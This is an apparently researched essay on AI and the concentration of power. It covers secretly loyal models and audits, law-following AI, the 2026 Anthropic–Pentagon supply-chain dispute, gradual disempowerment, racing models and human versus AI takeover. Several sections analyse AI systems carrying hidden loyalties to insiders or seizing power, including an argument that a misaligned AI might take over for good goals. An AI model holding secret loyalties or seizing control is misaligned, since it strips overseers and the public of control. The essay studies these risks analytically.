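Law-following AI would refuse unlawful orders, even from its owner. Cotra proposes requiring companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Soldiers in many countries already have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders, and this requirement would extend that duty to the machines that replace them.

This would work best against a military coup, which is plainly illegal. It is weaker against an executive coup, because an elected leader can change the law before giving the order. In a constitutional crisis, both sides usually claim that the law supports them, and the courts may take months to decide. An AI army that had to wait for the courts would do nothing in the meantime, and if Davidson is right about the 10%, that inaction could be what the plotters need.

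An AI army could instead have orders to defend the constitution actively. But it would then have to decide for itself who the lawful government was and use force on that basis, which would be a large new power. A more cautious version would let AI systems report suspicious orders to several independent authorities but never fight on their own judgement. Plotters would still find it harder to hide how little support they had.

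### Checks on people inside AI companies

Independent audits are meant to detect secret loyalties in a model. Auditors can test the model and examine how the company trained it and who had access. The main weakness of audits is that a model's real goals may be hard to measure, so finding nothing may only mean that the tests were not good enough. Access to training records helps because auditors can then look for unauthorised changes by people as well as strange behaviour by the model.

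The AI Futures Project thinks a sufficiently concerned government could stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be much easier than preventing AI from developing bad goals of its own. It recommends transparency early on and, later, tamper-proof oversight of everyone at an AI company, including the chief executive. Ideally, no single person or AI system would understand all of the company's security arrangements.

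Current policy falls well short of this. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. Such audits might catch a disloyal engineer, but they are much less likely to catch a chief executive whom the board trusts, and they cannot protect the public from a plan that the board supports.

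Whistleblower protection applies to all three risk factors, but only if someone knows what is happening. SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it defines these risks by deaths, injuries and financial damage. A quiet transfer of power might not cause any of these at first.

Automation also reduces the number of potential witnesses. According to *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development. Companies could partly compensate by letting AI systems raise concerns with people outside the management chain, but this would not help if the systems were secretly loyal to management.

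### Spreading access to AI

A government that buys AI from several suppliers is harder for any one of them to control. This protects against both secret loyalties and exclusive access, but the benefit depends on how much of the government plotters must control. Suppose an army uses ten suppliers, each with an independent 2% chance of having a secret loyalty. The chance that most of them do is negligible, but the chance that at least one does is 18%, compared with 2% for a single supplier. If controlling a tenth of the army is enough for a coup, buying from more suppliers could increase the risk.

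Buying military AI from several suppliers works better when each system can help expose or stop the others, and when the systems really are different. Cotra expects companies to train these systems in broadly similar ways, so the same flaw could affect all of them.

She also proposes tackling exclusive access directly by requiring companies to offer every model they use internally for sale to anyone. Rivals and public bodies could then defend themselves with equally good AI, and outsiders would know how capable the best models were. But some models are dangerous to sell to everyone. In spring 2026, Anthropic at first restricted its Mythos model to its own staff and selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws. Giving some public institutions early access would avoid part of this danger, but someone would have to choose which ones.

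Legislatures and courts might be able to stop a takeover. If only the executive has advanced AI, it can produce more regulations, legal arguments and secret programmes than a few hundred legislators and their staff can read. With equally capable systems, committees and judges could examine them at a similar speed. But they would still depend on the executive for information and enforcement. They would also need AI that the executive had not chosen for them. Otherwise, a disloyal system could end up advising the institutions meant to catch it.

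### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested some of these safeguards. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, both of which would be useful to a leader planning an executive coup.

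In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026), which led to two court cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. In April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

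Lin ruled against the government again in August. She found that it had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no clear basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit appeals court disagreed about the risk and upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing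 that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The Pentagon had a legitimate worry that if a company can alter or switch off the AI an army depends on, its chief executive has power over the army that no voter approved. Anthropic's worry was also legitimate, because a company that can set no limits on its product cannot refuse to help a government watch its own citizens. Limiting the power of either the company or the government in this way strengthens the other.

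Henderson's distinction is useful because a government can read an open restriction and buy from someone else if it dislikes it, but it cannot do this with a secret loyalty. Secret loyalties are what a law against sabotage most needs to catch. If courts treat open restrictions the same way, companies that want government contracts have a reason not to publish limits on what governments may do with their AI. The technology industry association CCIA also objected to the ruling, arguing in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that it widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

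The case also shows the risk of relying on courts. At the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could legally second-guess the defence secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judges often defer to the executive on national security, and a leader who wanted to misuse military AI would probably present the plan as a national security matter. But Lin's ruling against the government remained in force, so the courts did place some limit on what the government could do.

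Neither side could dictate to the other. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government was looking for a way to use Mythos against cyber threats while it defended the designation in court. A company with a uniquely capable model has some bargaining power even after a government blacklists it. But the Pentagon could prepare to move its classified work to other suppliers within weeks. Having several suppliers protected it from depending on Anthropic and also made it easier to get around Anthropic's refusal.

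On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

A law that banned certain uses of AI would be a better safeguard than a clause in one company's contract. It would apply to every supplier, and neither a chief executive nor a president could waive it alone. It would not help much if the president's allies controlled the legislature, or if the government kept violations secret. But the limits would no longer depend on a negotiation between a company and the officials they are meant to restrain.

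A reader of Cotra's essay thought the government would probably take over AI companies, partly or fully, which would give the executive branch great control over what the most capable AI is trained to do. That would remove the danger from company chief executives but increase the danger from the executive branch, which nonplus considers larger. If a state takes control of AI companies, it will therefore need new checks on the executive branch at the same time.

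### Could warnings make a coup more likely?

Publicising these risks could give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade rival groups that they must do so before someone else does. 80,000 Hours replies that most people in power would themselves benefit from preventing its extreme concentration, because each of them is more likely to lose a contest for control than to win it. Senators, generals and the heads of rival companies would all have much to lose if one small group took over.

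This reply is persuasive if people can agree on safeguards and check that others follow them. It is weaker if someone believes a rival is about to succeed, because joining the contest may then seem safer than trusting the safeguards.

Fear of one person controlling AGI helped motivate the creation of OpenAI, which then raced against Google's DeepMind. In an email made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that one of the organisation's goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He and his colleagues worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one. But in the same email, Sutskever also opposed giving anyone at OpenAI a position from which they could become a dictator.

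Industry leaders were therefore discussing this danger years before Davidson and colleagues published their report. Silence about it now would mostly prevent legislators and voters from learning what the companies already know. Legislators and voters can demand audits and limits on military AI without a public account of how someone might carry out a coup.

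## Would governments still serve people whose work they no longer need?

Power could also concentrate without anyone seizing it. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and do skilled work, which gives citizens some influence even where elections are unfair. If AI provided the revenue, military force and skilled work instead, governments would have less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them.

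David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks democracy spread through competition between nations rather than moral enlightenment. In his account, countries that schooled their people and gave them a say in government developed stronger armies and richer economies. AI that could replace people as soldiers and workers would remove that advantage.

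### Taxes and strikes

According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment made up just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024, and 46% of British revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) explains that a fall in workers' share of income worsens the budget deficit because governments tax labour more heavily than capital.

Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 15% of income from capital, and workers earn 60% of national income. It collects 24% of national income, three-quarters of it from wages. If workers' share falls to 20%, it collects 18%, and only a third of that comes from wages. But if automation has also doubled national income, the government has 50% more money than before. If half the workforce then refused to pay tax, the government would lose about 17% of its revenue, compared with 37.5% before. The government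 could therefore become richer while depending less on its workers.

Ordinary strikes would lose their force too, because "you can't withdraw labour no one wants", as the forum post *The benevolence of the butcher* puts it. They still work today, while employers need the workers who strike. Dorrell reports that American dockworkers won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they had demanded. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in scripts in 2023, after striking for nearly five months.

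### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools partly because educated adults pay more tax, but once most revenue comes from AI, a school is only a cost. Drago and Laine accept that parents may still want human teachers, but they doubt that anyone would have an incentive to fund the schools. They call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

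Under the intelligence curse, some people are still in charge. Under gradual disempowerment, a concept that Kulveit and colleagues introduced in 2025, there may be no human group in control. People lose influence step by step as machines outcompete them in one role after another. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this process with older accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize power.

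A finance ministry's AI might draft better budgets than its staff. Ministers who overruled it would get worse results and lose office, so their successors would stop overruling it. Companies whose executives insisted on understanding every contract would lose business to competitors that didn't. AI could end up making most of the important decisions without anyone choosing that outcome or any AI system plotting it. Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper on gradual disempowerment, told 80,000 Hours that human control over states is already very weak in many ways.

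The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment call for different remedies. Under the intelligence curse, a president who had lost the incentive to fund schools could still decide to fund them, so the remedy would be to restore the incentive. Gradual disempowerment could leave nobody in control of the government, and new incentives for the president would then achieve little. People would have to act before they lost control, by continuing to make important decisions themselves even when AI would decide better.

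Some people dispute that gradual disempowerment is a separate danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that its most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI, which does not do what people intend, or end with power concentrated among humans. If every AI system does what its owner wants, the owners are still giving the orders. A defender of the idea could reply that competition leaves the owners little choice, because any owner who stopped automating would lose to the others. But if only a few owners were left, they could agree to stop automating and would then hold the power themselves.

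*Why do we need social singularity?* also points out that the gradual accounts assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might instead provoke a political revolt long before machines could do everything, while workers still had a lot of leverage.

### Does oil money make governments less democratic?

A state that lives on oil money, which political scientists call a rentier state, already has a large income that its citizens did not earn. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether such states are less democratic, using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He predicted each country's score on a ten-point democracy scale from its circumstances five years earlier, including its income and its democracy score at that time.

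Ross found that oil had a substantial effect. Oil exports worth about 45% of economic output, as in Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, would lower a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals did similar harm, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and usually brings the state little money. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were also more democratic. When Ross added these taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%, so taxation may explain part of the effect but probably not most of it. Oil can also pay for patronage and security forces.

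Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, instead followed countries from before they became major producers. They compared Venezuela, which discovered oil in 1917, with neighbouring Colombia, which found only trivial amounts, and not until 1977. Both were poor and authoritarian in 1917. If oil had harmed Venezuelan democracy, Venezuela should have done worse than Colombia afterwards. Across the major exporters they studied, Haber and Menaldo found that dependence on oil or minerals had no effect on democracy. In a larger 2011 study, with data going back to 1800, they again found no resource curse. Ross had noted a similar weakness in his own results, where oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects, a method that removes permanent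 differences between countries.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that from 1940 to 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the oil producers' rate. Andersen and Ross think this is because a few foreign companies took most of the oil profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms.

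This explanation is plausible but disputed. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income on three measures of democracy and civil rights. There is stronger evidence that oil helps autocrats stay in power than that it destroys established democracies. If the comparison with AI holds, it therefore suggests more about whether China will become democratic than about whether the United States will remain democratic.

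### Norway, Botswana and Oman

Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its public fund was worth more than $300,000 per person in 2025, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. It is also one of the world's most democratic countries. But it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest, capable bureaucracy long before it found oil. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden is therefore unsure how far other countries could copy Norway.

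Botswana had no such head start. Prospectors found its first big diamond deposit in 1967, a year after independence. By 1995 its mineral exports, mostly diamonds, were worth 35% of its output, the highest share in Ross's data. Ross's estimates imply that a share this large would lower a country's score on the democracy scale by about 1.6 points. Yet Botswana has held regular multiparty elections since independence. One party won all of them until 2024, when it lost and gave up power peacefully. A country can therefore depend on resource money and stay democratic without decades of earlier democratic practice, though two successes do not show how often this happens.

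Autocracies with similar resource income can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that autocrats who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to prevent one. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could detect plots early and use armed drones against an uprising.

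### How AI revenue differs from oil revenue

Like oil, AI needs a lot of capital and few workers, and a small number of companies or states may control it. AI could be worse for citizens than oil in two ways. First, Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries because its oil will run out or become less valuable, but AI keeps improving, so a state that relies on it may not have that reason. Second, an oil state still needs people to staff its army, police and ministries, and AI could eventually do that work too.

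Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Companies rather than governments currently receive most of the revenue from AI, and competition passes much of its value on to customers. Oil did little visible harm to democracy when companies kept most of the profits. An AI company, unlike an oil field, can also threaten to move abroad, which limits how much a government can take from it. Dorrell warns, however, that a government that depends on taxes from big technology companies might start to serve a narrower group of corporate interests. If five companies paid most of the taxes, ministers would have good reason to please them.

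Governments are still far from that position. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift towards the revenue pattern of resource states, such as Saudi Arabia, which gets 75% of its revenue from oil. Such a shift would be a useful warning of growing dependence on AI, but Norway shows that it would not prove that the government had stopped serving its people.

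Ross's results also suggest that rich countries are safer. In his model, a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Yet rich oil producers such as Norway still have large industries that need workers. No country in Ross's data had an economy that could run without its people, so his model provides little evidence about full automation.

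### Why rich countries support people who don't work

Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers do not value highly, including disabled people and especially the elderly. They see no law of nature preventing these payments from continuing indefinitely.

Trammell and Ho also explain how the payments could survive without pressure from the recipients. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes today, the others in effect act against him by funding the courts that make him pay. Each keeps paying because the same would happen to anyone who stopped. This arrangement could continue after AI had replaced all workers, as long as the rich expected one another to uphold it. But they understand why people might want more security than "the equilibrium of a carefully constructed game among the wealthy".

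Fast economic growth would make it cheaper to support people. If supporting everyone at today's standard of living cost 20% of national income and the economy then grew tenfold, the same support would cost 2%. Drago and Laine worry that a state paying a universal income would fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI. This disadvantage would be small if the payments took 2% of national income, although a government in a desperate arms race might still cut them.

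The comparison with today's welfare states is weak because people who don't work now have allies who do. Pensioners have working children, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to grow old. A disabled person's parents can vote, strike or move abroad. A government that abandoned these groups would anger many people whose labour it still needed. Groups with fewer allies, such as homeless people and migrants without legal status, often get much less help. If AI replaced nearly all workers, these allies would lose their economic leverage.

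People whose work was no longer needed would still have their votes. If a majority depended on public payments, they would be a larger voting bloc than pensioners are now, and no party could win a fair election without them. The existing welfare state is therefore good evidence that democracies can support people whose work they don't need. It is much weaker evidence that a leader would have to keep holding fair elections once AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help cancel them.

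### Could AI make citizens stronger?

AI could also help people hold governments to account. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use it to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. Such checks take time and expertise today. If politicians expected instant checks, they might make fewer dubious claims.

Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which using AI to investigate political questions made people more accurate and better at telling true information from false, about as much as ordinary internet searches did. The experiment shows that AI can inform voters, but not that it gives them much more power than they already had. AI may help more with work that few people would do by hand. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched a project whose software, Rosie, searches the expense claims of members of parliament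 for suspicious items and publishes the results.

Such tools depend on courts, journalists and voters who can act on what they learn. Page adds that the AI must serve its user's interests and that AI companies must have limited influence over what it tells people. A citizen whose only advice came from the AI of a company eager to please the government would be easier to mislead than one who had no AI.

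Governments can also use AI to watch their critics. In East Germany's final years, its secret police, the Stasi, had around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. Page warns that AI could monitor every citizen at a fraction of the cost. He also cites a study of purchases in China, which found that local unrest increased the authorities' demand for facial recognition. People could use AI to organise a protest, but a government that could read their messages might stop it before it began.

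## Is the world safer with one AI leader or several?

A single leader in AI would have nobody to race against, but nobody could stop it from abusing its power either. Several leaders could restrain one another, but each would have a reason to neglect safety in order to get ahead.

### The case for one leader

Building AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, so careful developers risk losing to careless ones. A developer with no close rivals could hold back a new system for six months to run more tests. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies this reasoning to countries in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks the greatest danger is a close race between democracies and authoritarian states during an intelligence explosion, because each side would abandon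 caution out of fear of the other.

Fewer developers also means fewer chances for a catastrophic mistake. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe to release. The chance that at least one releases it is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single developer. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the least cautious actor decides for everyone. A 2020 survey counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Several were run by people who dismissed safety concerns, though very few of the 72 programmes could afford to train a frontier model today.

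A single project would be easier to oversee, since inspectors would have only one organisation to watch. If one country dominated all the others, a great-power war would also be less likely, since it needs at least two great powers. But before that country became dominant, rivals that expected to lose their nuclear deterrent might attack first.

### How racing reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

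A team gets 1 point if it builds AI that works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds AI that works, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. A higher µ means that skill matters more and cutting safety helps less.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1, µ is 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 90%. If one team drops to 89%, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.9 points, so the team gains about 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now a percentage point higher, which lowers its expected score by 0.005. The team therefore does better by cutting safety, and the same is true for the other team. They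 stop only at a safety level of 50%, where the gain and loss from another one-point cut are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected score is half what it would be if both had chosen full safety.

When nobody knows anyone's capability, the general solution is s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Adding a third team raises the chance of disaster to 67%, because each team wins only a third of the time and so loses less by making its own AI more dangerous. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the chance of disaster to zero. The table gives the chance of disaster under different assumptions about what teams know.

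| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. In an idealised race experiment, falling behind pushed human participants towards unsafe development (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 2026). But in the third row, teams that already know their own capability become safer when they learn about their rivals, because a team with a large lead has room to be careful.

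More teams can also reduce the danger. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

This model leaves out a drawback of secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms find it harder to keep a slow pace when their capabilities are hidden. Teams acting alone may be tempted to take risks if they know a rival is close, but teams that have agreed to slow down need to see that none of them has secretly sped up.

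The percentages in the table depend on the chosen values, so they are not forecasts. The model supports the claim that fewer racers means fewer accidents, but it leaves out what the winner might do with its power. It counts a race as a success whenever the winner's AI does what the winner wants, even if the winner uses it to rule everyone else.

### How the prospect of a monopoly makes racing worse

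How much a team fears a rival's victory depends partly on what the rival would do afterwards. A country that expected to keep its independence and a share of the gains would have a fairly low e. A country that expected permanent domination might see a rival's victory as equal to a disaster, an e of 1, or have an even higher e if it would prefer the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes the extreme case, in which states that see coming second as infinitely bad will race however large the possible catastrophe.

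A plan to end up with one leader can therefore make the race more dangerous while it lasts. If µ is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a 33% chance of disaster. If two of them merge and both remaining teams become convinced that the winner will take everything, enmity rises to 1 and the chance of disaster rises to 50%, even though fewer teams are racing. A believable promise to share the winnings should have the opposite effect, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to the same model.

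### The case for several leaders

When there are several leading AI developers, each has the expertise to examine the others' systems and a commercial reason to expose their faults. Customers who distrust one company can use another. Developers also choose different values for their AI. If almost everyone took advice from one system, a mistake in its values could spread through society before anyone noticed. Someone trying to seize power would also have to take control of several organisations.

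Competition can also improve safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Good practices could plausibly spread this way, but Amodei has an interest in believing that they do, and the process works best for practices that recruits and customers can see.

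A balance between several leaders may do little to protect the people who live under them. Amodei warns in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful states could divide the world into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. None could conquer the others, but each could use AI to repress its own population. Citizens therefore need checks on power within their own country as well as a balance between countries.

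### A single national or Western project

Some proposals would merge all Western AGI development into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. The paper presents this conclusion as very uncertain, but argues that no one should be very confident that merging would be good.

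Merging Western AI projects would reduce racing between Western companies, though regulation could achieve part of that reduction. The effect on racing with China is unclear. Pooling Western chips could extend the American lead and give the United States more time to slow down before it built superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if the American government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, it might find it politically difficult to slow down, however far ahead it was.

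Thieves need to break into only one developer to steal a frontier model, so a single project would leave fewer systems to protect. If each of five projects has an independent 10% chance of having its model stolen, the chance that at least one does is 41%. A single project would probably be more secure than the average of the five, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Merging the five would make theft more likely overall only if the single project's risk exceeded 41%, about four times the risk for each separate project.

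A single project would more clearly concentrate power, because no Western competitor could expose any secret loyalties it had or offer everyone else equally good AI. It would also work more closely with the American government than several projects could, since the president would have less time for each of them. Its founders could limit its power, for example by letting it only train and test basic models, which private companies would then adapt and sell. But while companies with competitors must sell good products to keep their customers, a monopoly that did so only because of a rule could drop the rule once it was powerful enough.

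Developers won't necessarily merge, even if training becomes extremely expensive. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both make money. Forethought also suggests preventing the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader could even have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. Forethought limits its verdict to a Western project, and in another note it tentatively favours an international one.

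### Would rule by a few people be worse than rule by AI?

Merging AI projects might make a takeover by misaligned AI less likely but a takeover by a few people more likely. Suppose it cuts the first risk from 10% to 7% and raises the second from 5% to 10%. If both outcomes are equally bad, merging increases the total risk from 15% to 17%. If AI takeover is twice as bad, merging is slightly better.

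Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025) tentatively concludes that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. Davidson argues that today's AI models are kinder and more honest than most people because developers can monitor them constantly in training and reward good behaviour, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness.

Comparing a human takeover with an AI takeover means comparing the people and AI systems that would actually seize power, and both would be worse than average. A human dictator is likely to be unusually ruthless, and may be sadistic or vengeful. An AI system that took over would be one whose training had failed in some important way. We also know less about what AI systems might want than about what people want, and most people at least value happiness and friendship.

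Davidson replies that an AI takeover would show that developers failed to make the system accept human control, which is only moderate evidence that they also failed to give it good values. The system might seize power to pursue goals that most people would recognise as good. He also thinks a highly intelligent system would avoid some disastrous mistakes that a human ruler could make.

His argument relies heavily on later systems resembling today's chatbots. He acknowledges that developers may increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness. A system whose main goal was to finish tasks efficiently might create a future with almost nothing that people value. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

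There is too little evidence to settle this. A secure and immensely rich human ruler might have little reason to mistreat anyone, but millions of people would still depend on the character of that ruler and of whoever came next. It would be risky to accept a much higher chance of either outcome because we assume it is milder.

### A lead held by democracies

Amodei wants democracies to stay ahead in AI. He argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that only comparably powerful AI could defend a country against AI-guided drones, hacking and surveillance. Because AI helps build better AI, a country that falls behind may never catch up. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

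He proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another, deny them to adversaries, and defend each other. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would. Anthropic says democracies already have a substantial lead in compute, which would put the coalition in a strong starting position.

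This plan would spread power more widely than a single American project and give outsiders something to gain by joining. But a government that does not want to become a democracy might see the coalition as an attempt to overthrow it. That would increase the hostility that makes racing dangerous. Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests.

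Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead in AI models would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant.

Democracies could also misuse their lead. Amodei ranks them as the second most serious threat, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. But each member of his coalition would keep full authority over its own affairs. If the American government turned AI against its citizens, its allies could protest, though they might depend on the United States for both chips and defence.

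### Wide access and defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make everyone harder to dominate. His programme of "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (*d/acc*, Buterin, 2025) would speed up technology that helps people defend themselves more than it helps them attack, and would favour tools that spread power. His examples include open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air. He compares the result to democratic Switzerland, where people are well defended without depending on a lord in a castle.

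This approach does not require anyone to trust a leader's promises, because people who can protect themselves are harder to coerce. But some threats may have no cheap defence. If Amodei is right that a country needs comparably powerful AI to resist an AI-guided attack, defences such as clean air and secure software will not be enough.

Giving everyone the same AI model would not give them equal power, because those with more chips could run more copies. Commercial incentives may also favour technologies that are not defensive, and *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that culture alone would keep people committed to defensive ones for centuries.

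Besides defensive technology, Buterin proposes legal liability for those who build, supply and use AI, and a worldwide mechanism for a "soft pause" in industrial-scale computing, according to Coinlive. The pause could give defence time to catch up if it fell behind.

### A halt to superintelligence

Some people want to halt the development of superintelligence until there are institutions able to govern it, so that nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. Most of them want every country to stop together. For example, the campaign group Pause AI wants an international treaty that China would also sign, according to *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.

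A halt would leave American companies with the best models and most of the compute, although they could no longer extend their lead through automated AI research. As chips became cheaper, secret projects would become easier, so enforcement would have to become stricter. Whoever enforced the halt would need the power to inspect every large data centre, and that power could be dangerous without independent oversight.

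Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable" because he worries that authoritarian states would build the technology first and expects AI to bring great benefits, such as cures for most major diseases. But he does want to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

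That argument also supports a temporary halt, unless researchers need ever more capable models to keep learning. It leaves open who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's own company is winning the race.

### A tool for designing vaccines and pathogens

Suppose an AI system can predict how changes to a virus would affect its spread and the body's response. The system could help a laboratory prepare vaccines for future outbreaks or help someone else cause an outbreak.

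Attackers have an advantage in biology because, as Amodei explains, a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas defenders must organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. If 1,000 laboratories have unrestricted access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the tool in a year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10% a year. With ten laboratories, it is 0.1%. The other 990 laboratories could help design vaccines, but that would make up for the extra danger only if people could produce and deliver the vaccines faster than the pathogen spread.

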